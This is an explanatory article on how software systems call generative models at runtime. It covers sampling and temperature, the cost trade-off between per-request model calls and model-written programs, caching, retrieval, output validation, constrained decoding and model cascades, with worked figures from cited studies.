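# Generative models used at runtime as a component of AI systems

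## What does it mean to use a generative model at runtime?

A generative model is a machine-learning model that has learned a probability distribution over some kind of data, such as text, images, robot movements or future states of a scene, and can draw new examples from it. Runtime is the period when a deployed system handles real inputs. A system uses a generative model as a runtime component if it calls the model while it answers a user, processes a document or moves a robot arm, and if other parts of the system depend on the model's output. Chatbots, coding assistants, document-processing services and some robots work this way. Other systems don't contain a generative model when they run, but their developers used one earlier to make training data or write code.

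### Sampling

Developers train a generative model on a finite dataset, adjusting its parameters until its distribution is close to that of the data. The model then generates an output by sampling, which means drawing one outcome at random from its distribution, so likely outcomes appear often and unlikely ones rarely. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that only some model types can also compute how probable a given output was, so a surrounding system cannot always get a probability along with the output.

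A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary. From the context, which is everything the model receives as input for one call, it computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, a positive number that the developer usually sets. The program draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the context and repeats. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) works through one such step with three possible next tokens. At a temperature of 1, "cat" has a probability of 0.659, "ball" 0.242 and "car" 0.099. The program therefore draws "car" about one time in ten, and every later token then depends on it. Dividing the same scores by a temperature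 of 0.5 raises the probability of "cat" to about 0.86, and dividing them by 2 lowers it to about 0.50. As the temperature approaches zero, the procedure approaches always picking the most likely token, as *Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

Diffusion models, which are commonly used for images, learn to reverse a process that adds random noise to data until only noise is left. They generate new data by starting with noise and removing a little at each step. A world model predicts what will happen next, usually given an action, so a robot can use one to compare the likely results of two movements before making either. *Generative Models* (2026) finds that these different kinds of model all transform a simple distribution, such as random noise, into the complicated distribution of the data.

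### One company, three moments of use

For example, a company that processes invoices receives scans and PDFs from many suppliers and must turn each one into a record with a supplier, an invoice number, a date, a total and a bank account. *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate of 550 billion invoices a year.

The company might use a generative model only for training. Real invoices are confidential, and somebody has to label them by hand. A generative model can instead produce synthetic data, such as fifty thousand invented invoices whose correct fields the company already knows, and the company can train a small extraction model on them. A generative model can also supply simulated experience. For example, a language model can play the supplier in thousands of practice exchanges to train a program that chases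 suppliers for missing paperwork. The company can switch the generative model off once training ends, and it never receives a customer's invoice.

All of that happens at build time, the period before deployment when people write code, train models and run tests. A generative model's output can also go directly into the product at build time. For example, a developer gives the model a few hundred sample invoices and asks for a program that finds the date and the total. The model writes the code once, developers read, test, fix and install it, and the same code then handles every invoice. The code may still contain the model's mistakes, but people can inspect it before it handles any customer's invoice.

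At runtime, by contrast, the company calls the model for every invoice. A text-recognition component turns the scan into characters. Ordinary code combines those characters with an instruction to return five named fields, and sends both to the model as its context. The model generates the fields. More ordinary code then checks them and passes the record to either the payment system or a clerk. One possible check is that the net amount, tax and rounding add up to the gross amount. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) applied this rule and others to the output of an extraction tool. The tool got 94% of fields right, and its output passed 93% of the general consistency checks.

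Each call costs money and takes time, but the company makes it because suppliers lay out their invoices in ways that nobody listed beforehand, and scans are often poor. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared the options on 5,680 invoices and found that fixed pattern-matching rules recovered 20.3% of the key fields, while a model call per invoice recovered 80.0%. The rules did worst on customer names and currency amounts, where finding the right text depends on what surrounds it. The gap is probably smaller in general, since the rules were a baseline with no learning, and a patient team might write better ones. *From Chaos to Automation* (2025) found that loose pattern-matching did about as well as language models on fields with a regular shape, such as email addresses and phone numbers.

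Berger and Zorn (2024) make the same distinction in *AI Software Should be More Like Plain Old Software*. They use "AI software" for programs that call a language model while they run and "plain old software" for programs that do not. By this definition, the company's extraction code is plain old software, even though a model wrote it. The distinction matters to them because computer scientists have spent decades building guarantees of robustness, privacy and security into ordinary software, and a program that calls a language model at runtime loses those guarantees.

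### Models and systems

The invoice service is a system that contains a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generation, and a system as one or more models combined with other components for practical use. In the report's example, OpenAI's GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications.

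Confusing the model with the system leads to bad estimates of risk. If an extraction model gets 94% of fields right, the company cannot work out from that figure alone how many wrong payments it will make. That also depends on which errors the arithmetic check catches, which records go to a clerk, and how carefully the clerk looks. If the company replaces only the model, the system may behave differently even though its name and screens stay the same.

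Such systems are usually called "compound AI systems". The term dates from February 2024, when Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues published *The shift from models to compound AI systems* on the blog of Berkeley's AI research laboratory. The post defines a compound AI system as one that "tackles AI tasks using multiple interacting components", including repeated calls to models, search tools and other programs. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025), a survey of more than 220 papers, traces the term to this post.

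"The Shift from Models to Compound AI Systems" mainly argues that building a system around a model can improve results more than putting the same effort into training. In its hypothetical example, the best model solves 30% of programming-contest problems, and tripling its training budget would raise that to 35%. A system that samples many programs from the existing model and tests each one might reach 80%. The article cites Google's AlphaCode as a similar case. It also gives other reasons to build systems. A trained model's knowledge is limited to its training data, while a system can look things up. Developers can filter a system's outputs, but they can hardly guarantee what a model alone will do. A model also has one fixed quality and price, while the amount worth spending on an answer varies widely between applications.

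The essay predicted that compound systems would stay ahead even as models improved. Since then, some of what it counted as system design has moved into the models. In early 2024, developers used elaborate prompting strategies to get step-by-step reasoning; Bengio and colleagues describe newer models that developers train to produce those steps. Search, access controls and output filters remain outside the models, and Bengio and colleagues still describe ChatGPT as a system of many parts.

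Definitions of the term vary in breadth. Chen and colleagues require a large language model at the core. The Berkeley definition does not, and it came with the example of self-driving cars, a field where most leading designs already had several specialised components. Under the broader definition, a robot also counts if a diffusion model generates its movements and a conventional controller checks them.

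The essay also raised the design question of whether ordinary code or a model should decide what happens next, and today's systems differ on this. In the invoice service, code decides and calls the model to fill in fields. In an agent, a model chooses a series of actions and receives their results, so it also generates the order of steps.

### The jobs a model can do

Whoever holds control, a generative model can do several different jobs inside a running system.

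| Job | What goes in and what comes out | Instance |
|---|---|---|
| Propose candidates | A task goes in; possible answers come out, none of them accepted yet | AlphaCode 2 generated up to a million programs for one coding problem and then filtered them, in the account of Zaharia and colleagues |
| Judge candidates | An answer and some evidence go in; a verdict or a score comes out | A second language model checks that an answer relates to the passages a search tool retrieved |
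| Predict consequences | The present state and a possible action go in; a forecast comes out | A warehouse robot's world model forecasts how a stack of boxes will move if the arm pulls out the lowest one |
| Choose actions | Observations and a goal go in; the next action comes out | OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, turns camera images and a written instruction into robot commands |
| Repair inputs | A damaged input goes in; a cleaned version comes out | A diffusion model removes smudges from a scanned invoice before text recognition |
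| Translate between formats | Content in one form goes in; the same content in another form comes out | A language model turns an invoice into a record with named fields, as in the tests by Trooskens and colleagues |
| Build an interface on request | A request and some data go in; a working screen comes out | A clerk asks to compare two suppliers' prices, and a language model writes a page with a chart and a date filter |

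One system often uses generative models for several jobs. AlphaCode 2 used language models to write programs and score them, a module to run the code, and another model to group the programs. AlphaGeometry, a Google system for olympiad geometry, used a language model only to suggest constructions to add to a diagram, and a symbolic engine worked out what followed from them.

The harm a mistake does also depends on the model's job. A wrong program among a million does little harm if a test discards it. A wrong verdict from a judge lets a bad answer through. A wrong action may already have moved a robot arm by the time anyone notices. A wrong repair is hard for later components to detect, because they receive only the cleaned version and can't compare it with the original.

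### What sets a generative component apart

Engineers have established ways of coping with imperfect parts, such as disks that fail and sensors that drift. These methods fit generative models badly, partly because a model's outputs are samples. Sending a model the same invoice twice may produce two different records. One successful test therefore shows only that a correct answer is possible. Lowering the temperature makes the outputs vary less, though in practice some variation can remain even at zero.

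Errors that look like correct answers are harder to deal with. A failed disk usually returns an error code, but a language model that misreads an invoice number normally returns another number with the right length and style. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) attributes this to the training objective. Initial training raises the probability that the model assigns to its training text, and no term in the objective measures whether the text is true. "High probability therefore means typical, not correct," he writes. The models' ability to generalize is useful but also contributes to these errors. A model can handle a layout it has never seen because similar contexts have similar internal representations, so what it learned from one carries over to another. This can also lead it to assign a high probability to a total that would be normal for this kind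 of invoice but is wrong for this one.

A system can catch a model's errors more easily in some fields than in others. *From Chaos to Automation* reports an accuracy of 0.80 on international bank account numbers, with many of the errors coming from confusion between the digit 0 and the letter O. These account numbers contain check digits, so a few lines of code can detect most such errors. If the model returns a due date of 12 March when the invoice has 21 March, only a comparison with the invoice will reveal the error, because both dates are valid and dates have no check digits.

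Often another company runs the model. Bengio and colleagues describe the ordinary commercial case, in which one company builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's AI and reaches it through an application programming interface, a set of rules by which one program calls another over a network. If the invoice company uses a model this way, it sends its customers' documents to an outside firm. It cannot inspect the model's parameters, and unless the contract provides otherwise, it does not decide when the provider updates or withdraws the model. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, would give it that control, but the company would have to run the model itself.

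## When should the model be called at runtime rather than beforehand?

The invoice company can either pay for a model call on every invoice or run a program that a model wrote once. Each call costs about the same, while the program costs a lot at the start and almost nothing after that, so the choice depends partly on how many invoices the company expects.

### The break-even point

Let G be the one-time cost of generating and checking the program, c the cost of one runtime call, and e the cost of running the program once. After N inputs, the company has spent cN if it calls the model each time, and G + eN if it uses the program. Setting the two totals equal gives the break-even number of uses:

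N* = G / (c − e)

Beyond N* inputs the program is cheaper. If e is as large as c, the program never pays for itself.

Trooskens and colleagues calculated N* in tokens for a function-calling task, in which the system has to pick the right function for a plain-language request and fill in its parameters. Calling Claude Opus 4.5 directly took 552 tokens per request. Generating a program took 9,600 tokens, and running it took none. N* is therefore 9,600 / 552, or about 17, and after 1,000 requests, direct calls have used 57 times as many tokens as the program.

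This figure leaves out people's time, which is often the largest part of G. At the prices in the same paper, a direct call costs about 2.15 cents. If a developer spends $1,000 worth of time specifying and reviewing the program, N* rises to about 46,500. A company with a million invoices a month reaches that number in two days, but one with 300 a month needs about 13 years. Falling model prices raise N* further, because they reduce c but not the cost of the developer's time.

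In some systems, c is the total cost of many calls. *Agentic Compilation* (2026) considers the task of filling in web forms, where an agent sends the model the state of the page at every step of every run. A ten-step form then takes ten calls per run, so a program that replaces them breaks even sooner. The paper's cost formula includes the cost of only one generation, however often the program runs, which is correct only while the website stays the same. If each redesign requires a new program, the company pays G again, and a program saves money only if it handles more than N* runs between redesigns.

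The same applies to invoices. Suppose the company generates a separate program for each supplier's layout, and N* is 17, as in the function-calling test. A supplier that bills monthly takes about a year and a half to send 17 invoices. If it changes its template every January, each program processes at most 12 invoices before it needs replacing, so it never reaches N*.

The formula also assumes that both options are equally accurate. If they aren't, the company can add the expected cost of errors to c and e. In the invoice test described earlier, pattern-matching rules missed 79.7% of key fields and a model call missed 20.0%. If correcting a field takes 50 cents of a clerk's time, corrections cost about 40 cents per field with the rules and about 10 cents with the model. A model call costing a few cents is then cheaper at any volume than the rules, even if they cost nothing to run.

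### Writing the program in advance

Trooskens and colleagues call their design "compiled AI", by analogy with a compiler, which translates a program once so that a computer can run it many times. A person first describes the workflow in a structured text file. The system selects tested templates for routine work such as database access and retries, and the model writes only the business logic, typically 20 to 50 lines. The code then goes through four checks:

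- a scan for known security weaknesses
- a check of syntax and data types
- a trial run in an isolated environment
- a comparison of its outputs with known correct answers

If the code fails a check, the model receives the errors and generates a new version.

The system completed 384 of 400 function-calling tasks, and the checks caught all 16 failures before deployment. The 16 failed programs had passed the first three checks and ran without crashing, but they returned wrong values, so only the comparison with correct answers exposed them. A company without such answers would have deployed them. The paper also reports that every deployed program was reliable, but it labels this result a "simulated ablation", and the programs ran on a benchmark rather than in a working business.

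Trooskens and colleagues also calculated the costs rather than measuring them. For a million transactions a month, they put the total at $555 for compiled programs and $22,000 for direct calls. Both totals include $500 for infrastructure and nothing for staff. The rest is token counts multiplied by assumed prices of $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. At a third of those prices, direct calls would cost about $7,700, which is about 15 times the cost of compiled programs instead of 40 times. They did measure speed, and the median request took 4.5 milliseconds with a compiled program and about 2 seconds with a direct call.

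Compilation works best when the inputs are already structured. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) studied rules for predicting which start-up founders will succeed. Earlier systems asked a model to apply each rule to each founder. With 30 rules and 4,500 founders, that requires 135,000 answers, and the same question can get a different answer when repeated. But the founders' profiles consist of named fields, such as university ranking and company size, so a rule like "has sold a company before" is one line of code. The study had GPT-5.2 write 30 rules in each of two rounds, discarded those that failed statistical tests, and ran the rest as ordinary code.

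Of the founders the resulting system picked, 37.5% had succeeded, compared with 30.0% of those GPT-4o picked when asked directly. On a score that also counts the successful founders a system misses, the two did about equally well, with 25.0% and 25.7% respectively. So the main gains were lower cost and repeatability. Evaluating more founders would not require more model calls, and an investor can read the rule behind each prediction.

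In many workflows, only a few steps need a model. Trooskens and colleagues give the example of a health insurer deciding whether to pay for a drug. A model reads the patient's notes and returns four facts, including a diagnosis and a blood-sugar level. Ordinary code sends the case to a person if the blood-sugar level is implausible, and otherwise applies the insurer's coverage rules. The model runs for every patient, but developers decide in advance when the program calls it and what form its answer must take.

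The hybrid was also tested on invoices, where it matched direct calls on key fields and did better on individual lines, at 80.4% against 74.5%. Its median time was 2.7 seconds per invoice, compared with 6.3 for a direct call, after an initial compilation of 57 seconds. Applying the break-even formula to these times gives 57 / (6.3 − 2.7), or about 16 invoices. However, about a tenth of the hybrid's runs needed retries, one of which took 183 seconds. These raised its mean time to 10.3 seconds, so the hybrid might not be faster for a particular invoice.

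### Writing the program while the system runs

A system can also generate a program when it first receives a new kind of input, and save the program for later use. *SAGAI-MID* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) describes middleware (software that sits between other programs) that does this for mismatched data formats. In the paper's example, a weather service sends temperatures in Celsius and times as text, while the program receiving the data expects Fahrenheit and times as a count of seconds.

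The middleware has two modes. In direct mode, the model matches the fields and converts the data itself, with a new call for every request. In code mode, the model writes a conversion function in Python. The middleware tests the function on a sample input, stores it, and runs it in under a millisecond on later requests with the same two formats. A production system would have to isolate that code, because executing it is a security risk.

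Across six models, direct mode produced exactly the right output 77% of the time on average, and code mode 83%. The largest difference was in converting dates, where code mode scored 95% and direct mode 56%. Larsen and Moghaddam attribute code mode's advantage to the test on sample input, which catches mistakes that direct mode leaves in its output. Code mode did slightly worse on converting sensor readings, scoring 50% to direct mode's 56%.

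These results come from ten scenarios with three runs per combination of settings, which the authors acknowledge is too few for firm claims about any one scenario. If code mode had failed one more scenario for every model, its average would have dropped by ten points, which is more than its lead. The choice of model affected cost at least as much as using code instead of calls. The tests cost from $0.18 to $6.25 per model, and the cheapest model was also the most accurate. A company may therefore save more by changing models than by replacing calls with code.

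The first request for a new pair of formats has to wait for the model because nothing is stored yet (a cold start). In code mode, such requests took 10 to 104 seconds on average, depending on the model. A client with a 30-second timeout would usually fail on that request with four of the six models. Larsen and Moghaddam switched off storage during the tests, so they did not measure how much time storage saves over a long series of requests. They suggest using direct mode for new formats and moving to stored code once the formats stop changing.

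The model can also produce a plan instead of code. Harikumar (2026), in *PlanCompiler*, gives a small model, GPT-4o-mini, a data-processing task and a library of 25 prewritten steps, such as reading a spreadsheet or sorting a table. The model returns a plan that names the steps, their order and their settings. Ordinary code then makes seven checks:

- every named step exists in the library
- every connection refers to steps in the plan
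- the output type of each step fits the input type of the next
- the plan contains no loops
- no step is left unconnected
- every step after the first has exactly one input
- every required setting is present

If the plan passes, ordinary code assembles a program from the stored steps and runs it without calling the model again. A new task therefore needs only one model call, however many steps it has.

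This system completed 278 of 300 tasks. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote Python freely from the same descriptions, completed 202 and 187. A task counted only if all three runs succeeded. Of the system's 22 failures, the checks rejected nine before any code ran. The other 13 plans passed the checks but produced the wrong output. One step in the library accepts any database query as text, and the checks do not examine the query. The checks also test only that a setting is present, so a plan that filters for salaries above 4,000 instead of 40,000 would pass.

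The comparison probably overstates the advantage the system would have on tasks that somebody else had chosen, because Harikumar aligned these tasks with the step library. About 45% of GPT-4.1's 98 failures came from giving a column of counts a name such as "total" or "frequency" when the test required "count", the name that the library's counting step always produces. Without those failures, GPT-4.1 would have completed roughly 246 tasks. The test software also replaced malformed connections in a plan with a simple chain before checking it, but it made no such repair to the freely written programs.

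Waiting time matters when a model writes a new program for each problem. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Costly Models*, gave 11 models 561 optimisation problems, such as routing and production planning. The models wrote programs that passed each problem to Gurobi, a solver that searches for the best solution. In 55.6% of 4,202 correct runs, waiting for the code took longer than preparing and solving the problem. The median wait ranged from 14 seconds for the fastest model to 231 seconds for the slowest, excluding any attempts before the final call. A delivery company that plans its routes with the same program every night waits for the code only once, while a service that writes a new program for each customer's problem makes every customer wait.

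The same measurements show that e is not always negligible. For every model, most of the correct programs took longer to solve than an expert's version on the same data. One took 7,065 seconds where the expert's took 15, a difference of almost two hours on every run. A reported optimal solution also doesn't prove that a program is correct, because the solver finds the best answer to the problem as the program defines it. Of the 4,602 programs for which the solver reported an optimal solution, 338 gave the wrong value. G therefore has to include a comparison with answers that the company knows from another source.

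### What needs a call at runtime

A developer can only write code for cases that somebody can describe beforehand. Open-ended language is the clearest example of input that can't be fully described this way. A supplier might write, "You've paid us twice for the pallets we took back in May." A program that searches for words like "refund" would miss this message, and nobody can list all the ways of saying it. The same limit applies to Mahesh and colleagues' rules about founders, which read the size of a former employer from a named field. A free-text job description might still need a model.

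Unforeseen formats, such as a new supplier's first invoice, are a similar problem. A stored program for another layout may find no due date or may extract the delivery date instead, so the first invoice needs a model call. The company can have a program written later if the supplier sends many invoices.

Some facts also arrive only after deployment. Ordinary code can handle these if a developer planned for them, for example by having it read today's exchange rate from a database. It cannot use an email in which a supplier announces that, starting in March, its prices will exclude delivery. A model won't have learned this in training either, but it can use the email if the system puts it in the model's context with the invoice. Robot designers face a related choice with world models, which they can run while the robot operates or use before deployment to generate practice data.

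Trooskens and colleagues recommend compiled code where every step has a well-defined answer, the hybrid where the order of steps is known but some require understanding language, and a runtime agent where the system has to discover the steps as it goes. This fits their results, although they tested only two kinds of task, and neither was open-ended enough to need an agent. They also say that production workflows are "almost always mixed", but they don't provide a count.

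### Caching and distillation

Two other arrangements reduce the cost of runtime calls without replacing the model with a program. One is caching, which means storing a result and reusing it when the same input comes back. If a share h of requests match a stored result, the average cost per request falls from c to (1 − h)c, plus a small amount for the lookup. A help desk where 40% of the questions are exact repeats would cut its model bill by about 40%. The invoice company would save almost nothing by storing answers, because every invoice has a new number. It could instead store a program for each layout, since layouts repeat.

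Stored answers can become wrong when the facts behind them change. Suppose the help desk stores the answer that customers have 30 days to pay, and the company then shortens the period to 14. The system will keep returning the old answer. A developer can delete each answer after a fixed time, but a short limit loses much of the saving in time and money, and a long one means the system returns more wrong answers. It is safer to store the version of the policy document with each answer and discard the answer when the document changes, but this only works if the developer knows which documents the answer depends on.

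Stored programs can go stale as well. Larsen and Moghaddam's middleware stores each conversion function under a fingerprint computed from the formal descriptions of the two data formats. If a service renames a field in its description, the fingerprint changes and the model writes a new function. But if the service starts sending temperatures in Fahrenheit and the field is still described as a number, the fingerprint stays the same. The old function then converts the temperature a second time, and the result is still a valid number. Larsen and Moghaddam leave regenerating functions ahead of such changes to future work.

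Distillation means training a small model on a large model's outputs so that the small model can do a narrow task at a lower price. The small model keeps some of the large model's flexibility, so unlike a program, it can handle wording that nobody planned for. But it still samples its outputs and can make mistakes that look plausible.

*Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026) compares the cost of training a multi-step procedure into a model with 8 billion parameters with that of giving a large commercial model the whole procedure in its context for every conversation. On a rented processor at $2.50 an hour, the small model cost about 65 times less per token than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The savings covered the cost of training within 500 conversations in every domain tested. Spread over 10,000 conversations, training added less than a cent to each, which implies a one-time cost of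 under $100.

Those token prices assume that the processor is busy. The researchers divided its hourly price by the number of tokens it can process when it handles many requests together. A company that reserves the processor all month pays about $1,800 even if few customers write in, so the commercial model could be cheaper at low volumes. Changing the procedure also costs more with the small model. With the large model, the company edits the instructions and the next conversation follows them. The small model follows the old procedure until somebody trains and tests it again, so a company that revises its procedures every week would pay the one-time cost every week.

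## How does a program call a model and use what it returns?

For every runtime call, ordinary code prepares the model's context and turns the returned text into something other components can use. Suppose a help desk sorts support tickets as urgent, normal or low priority. A shop owner writes, "Since this morning none of our tills can take card payments." The program has to end up with exactly one of the three labels, because the next component uses the label to choose a queue.

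### Assembling the context

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the program has to supply everything the model needs each time. For a ticket, the program sends an instruction, the three labels with their definitions, perhaps a few worked examples, and the customer's message. If the right label also depends on company documents that are too long to include in full, a retrieval step selects the few passages relevant to the ticket.

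Retrieval relies on an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers) in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Before deployment, developers split the documents into passages and store a vector for each one. When a ticket arrives, the program computes its vector, finds the nearest stored vectors and copies the matching passages into the context. A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity:

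sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the ticket's vector and d is a passage's. If q is (0.8, 0.6), a passage about payment failures with the vector (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.96, while one about changing a delivery address with the vector (−0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but the arithmetic is the same.

The nearest passage may still be the wrong one. Last year's policy on payment failures probably has almost the same vector as this year's, even if the two set different response times. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) measured a similar problem in a cache that reused a stored answer whenever a new question was close enough to an old one. With a similarity threshold of 0.98, all 22 reused answers were wrong, because the questions were near-duplicates about values that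 had since changed. That sample is too small to estimate the error rate for ordinary traffic, but a strict threshold offers little protection when two texts differ only in a date or an amount.

Code can narrow the search using facts that vectors capture poorly. In *Grounded Inference*, O'Neill (2026) proposes a design in which a program selects documents by timestamp and then passes them to the model. Adding extra passages as a precaution can make the results worse. O'Neill cites Liu and colleagues, who found that models use information at the start and end of a long context better than information in the middle. Retrieved passages can also contain hostile instructions if outsiders can write the passages.

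### Parsing, validating and retrying

The model samples its answer token by token, and the program receives it as text. Developers usually ask for a format such as JSON, which stores values under named fields, so that a parser can extract the priority. The model might return the requested field with the value "urgent", but it might also return "P1" or a paragraph of advice with no label.

A lenient parser that searches the text for one of the three words accepts more answers, but it would also treat "This is not urgent" as urgent. It is safer to parse strictly and then run a validator, which here is one line of code that checks whether the value is one of the three labels. If the check fails, the program can call the model again and include a plain description of the error, such as "Priority must be urgent, normal or low, and you returned P1." This gives the model more information than a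 bare error code.

Retries need a limit. Attempts on the same ticket are rarely independent. If 1% of tickets contain something that makes the model fail every time, such as a pasted error log that fills the context, at least 1% will still have no label after three attempts. If attempts were independent and 5% of answers failed validation, three attempts would leave only about one ticket in 8,000 without a label.

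O'Neill gives three attempts as an example limit. When they run out, the program stops, records the failed attempts and passes the case to a person. For the help desk, this is better than assigning "normal" by default, which would put a failed call about a payment outage in the same queue as a correctly labelled question about an invoice.

Retries also help only when something can detect the error. O'Neill argues that a model can't reliably find its own mistakes by rereading its work, and wants outside evidence, such as the result of running the code the model wrote. But in one step of the paper's design, the same model checks, in a fresh context, whether some extracted data agree with the documentation. The model has the documentation to check against, but its verdict is still a sampled output and can be wrong.

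### Constrained decoding

A program can also prevent malformed answers while the model is generating them. At each step, constrained decoding sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero (masking). It then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1 again (renormalising):

q(x) = p(x) / Σₜ p(t), where t ranges over the allowed tokens

Suppose the model assigns "urgent" a probability of 0.5, "normal" 0.3, "low" 0.1 and all other tokens together 0.1. Masking removes the other tokens, and dividing the three remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.9, gives 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11. The program always gets one of the three labels, and their relative probabilities stay the same.

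This works well because each label is a single token. With longer outputs, masking can change which answer the model gives, because it allows any token that can still lead to a valid ending, however unlikely the model was to produce that ending.

Suppose another customer asks for a different font on their receipts. With probability 0.9, the model begins its answer with the token "no", usually continuing to "not urgent", which isn't a valid label. Only 1% of the answers that begin this way continue to "normal", the only valid label starting with those letters. With probability 0.1, the model begins with "low", which is already a complete valid label. Both tokens are allowed, so masking leaves their probabilities unchanged. Once the program has drawn "no", however, the mask blocks "not urgent" and forces the output to "normal". The ticket is therefore labelled normal 90% of the time, although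 without the mask the model would write "normal" less than 1% of the time.

The alternative is to ask how likely each first token is, given that the whole output turns out valid. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) derives the formula for this. It multiplies each token's probability by h(x), the chance that the model, left to itself, would go on to complete a valid output after that token:

p(x | valid) = p(x) h(x) / Σₜ p(t) h(t)

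The product is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for "no" and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for "low". Dividing each by their sum, 0.109, gives "no" a probability of about 8% and "low" about 92%. So true conditioning usually gives the label that the model's answer implied, while masking usually gives the wrong one.

Rejection sampling generates complete answers without a mask and discards the invalid ones. This produces the correct distribution, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that the number of tries has no upper limit. In this example, only 10.9% of answers are valid, so the program needs about nine tries on average, and if it stopped after three, it would have no valid answer 71% of the time. Adding an error message after each failure may help, but it changes the context, so the result no longer follows the original distribution.

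Calculating h exactly is impractical because it requires summing over every possible continuation. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, trained a small model to estimate it, using 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar (the formal rules for valid output), each labelled as valid or invalid. They then used the estimates to adjust the probabilities of the allowed tokens. On average, this brought the output distribution four to five times closer to the correct one than masking did, measured by KL divergence, and took at most 1.25 times as long as masking. A competing method that corrects itself through repeated sampling ran up to 20 times slower than masking. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the language model itself with the mask on, rewarding it for good complete outputs.

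More simply, the help desk can name the levels 1, 2 and 3, define them in the context, and mask every other token, so that each answer is one token long. The model may still have given a masked token a higher probability, but the mask no longer forces it to finish a word whose first token was likely for another reason.

### Valid form and correct content

If the model wrongly labels the payment outage "low", the answer passes every test described so far. A wrong due date on an invoice also passes, as long as it is a real date.

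Some errors fall between bad format and bad content. For example, a grammar can require a support workflow to consist of steps joined by arrows, but it can't readily rule out arrows that form a loop. *Metamodel-Guided LLM Decoding for Consistent DSL Generation* (Chen, Babikian and Hernández López, 2026) presents MeMoDecode, a system that checks rules like the one against loops during generation. It is designed for domain-specific languages, which are small formal languages for one purpose, such as describing flowcharts or database queries.

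MeMoDecode masks tokens that its grammar doesn't allow. Whenever the model completes a meaningful unit, such as one step or one arrow, the system adds it to a structured representation of the output so far. A solver then checks whether any valid output could still include everything in that representation. If one could, the system saves a snapshot; otherwise, it discards the new unit, returns to the last snapshot and samples again. After 50 failed retries, it continues with the grammar alone, so the final output may still break a rule.

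The researchers tested six open-weight models on four languages and measured the share of outputs that obeyed all the rules. MeMoDecode raised this share by an average of 23 percentage points over unconstrained generation and 8 points over a grammar alone. About a third of the 23-point gain came from two Gemma models that almost never wrote a valid flowchart without a grammar, so the gain will probably be smaller for a company whose model already gets the format right.

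One of the languages, CLEVR, expresses questions about a picture as small programs. The results for Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, show how differently the two kinds of constraint can work:

| Llama 3.3 on CLEVR | Programs that obey all rules | Programs that give the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 64.8% | 58.0% |
| Grammar only | 58.2% | 52.0% |
| MeMoDecode | 77.0% | 65.7% |

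The grammar made this model worse. The distortion from masking may be part of the reason, although the study did not test for it. On Block, a language for queries about coloured blocks, 99.4% of the same model's programs obeyed the rules under MeMoDecode, but only 52.2% gave the right result.

Retries slow down weaker models more because these models make more mistakes. On CLEVR, MeMoDecode took about seven times as long as the grammar alone for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, about three times as long for one with 8 billion, and less than twice as long for one with 70 billion. Most of the extra time went to generating new text after a rejection, and little went to the solver. On an easier task, arranging terms into a hierarchy, the largest model's average time rose only from 11.2 to 11.8 seconds.

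A company could instead generate several complete outputs and keep one that passes. With the 8-billion-parameter model and the same number of output tokens, MeMoDecode produced a hierarchy that followed the rules for about 93% of requests, compared with 88% for repeated grammar-constrained generation. The two methods performed about equally well on CLEVR. MeMoDecode needs access to token probabilities and the ability to remove tokens already generated. Companies that sell access to their models usually don't provide these, so their customers have to check the output after generation.

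A verifier can find wrong content only if it has something to compare the content with. Elbakoury and colleagues tested four verifiers on the answers of small language models. One was a paid model call that gave a confidence score, and 81% of the answers it accepted with a score of 90 or more were wrong. Another used ordinary code to compare answers with the source text. It accepted only 27% of answers, but none of those were wrong. The test had 128 distinct prompts, so it could easily have missed a low error rate. A ticket's priority has no single source value to compare it with, so the help desk would need people to label a sample to measure errors.

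### Routing and cascades

Many tickets are easy, and a company may not want to pay for its strongest model on all of them. A router chooses a model for each request before any model has answered. A cascade calls a cheap model first and a stronger one only if confidence in the first answer is low. The confidence score can come from the first answer's token probabilities or from a separate check.

Let c₁ and c₂ be the costs of the cheap and strong calls, k the cost of the check, and a the share of cheap answers that the system accepts. The expected cost per request is:

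E[C] = c₁ + k + (1 − a) c₂

The cascade costs less than always calling the strong model if a, the share of cheap answers accepted, is greater than (c₁ + k) / c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the prices of a cheap and a strong call and k is the cost of checking an answer. Elbakoury and colleagues use illustrative prices of $0.0006 for a cheap call and $0.015 for a strong one. If the system accepts 90% of cheap answers and an automatic check costs $0.00003, the average cost is about $0.0021, a seventh of the strong model's price. If a mid-priced model does the checking at $0.006 per answer, the average rises to $0.0081 and almost half of the saving disappears. Every escalated ticket also waits for two calls in a row.

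Accepting more answers always lowers the cost in this formula, even if they are wrong. Accuracy depends on how often accepted answers are right and on how well the strong model does with the rest:

Accuracy = a × (accuracy on accepted answers) + (1 − a) × (strong model's accuracy on rejected requests)

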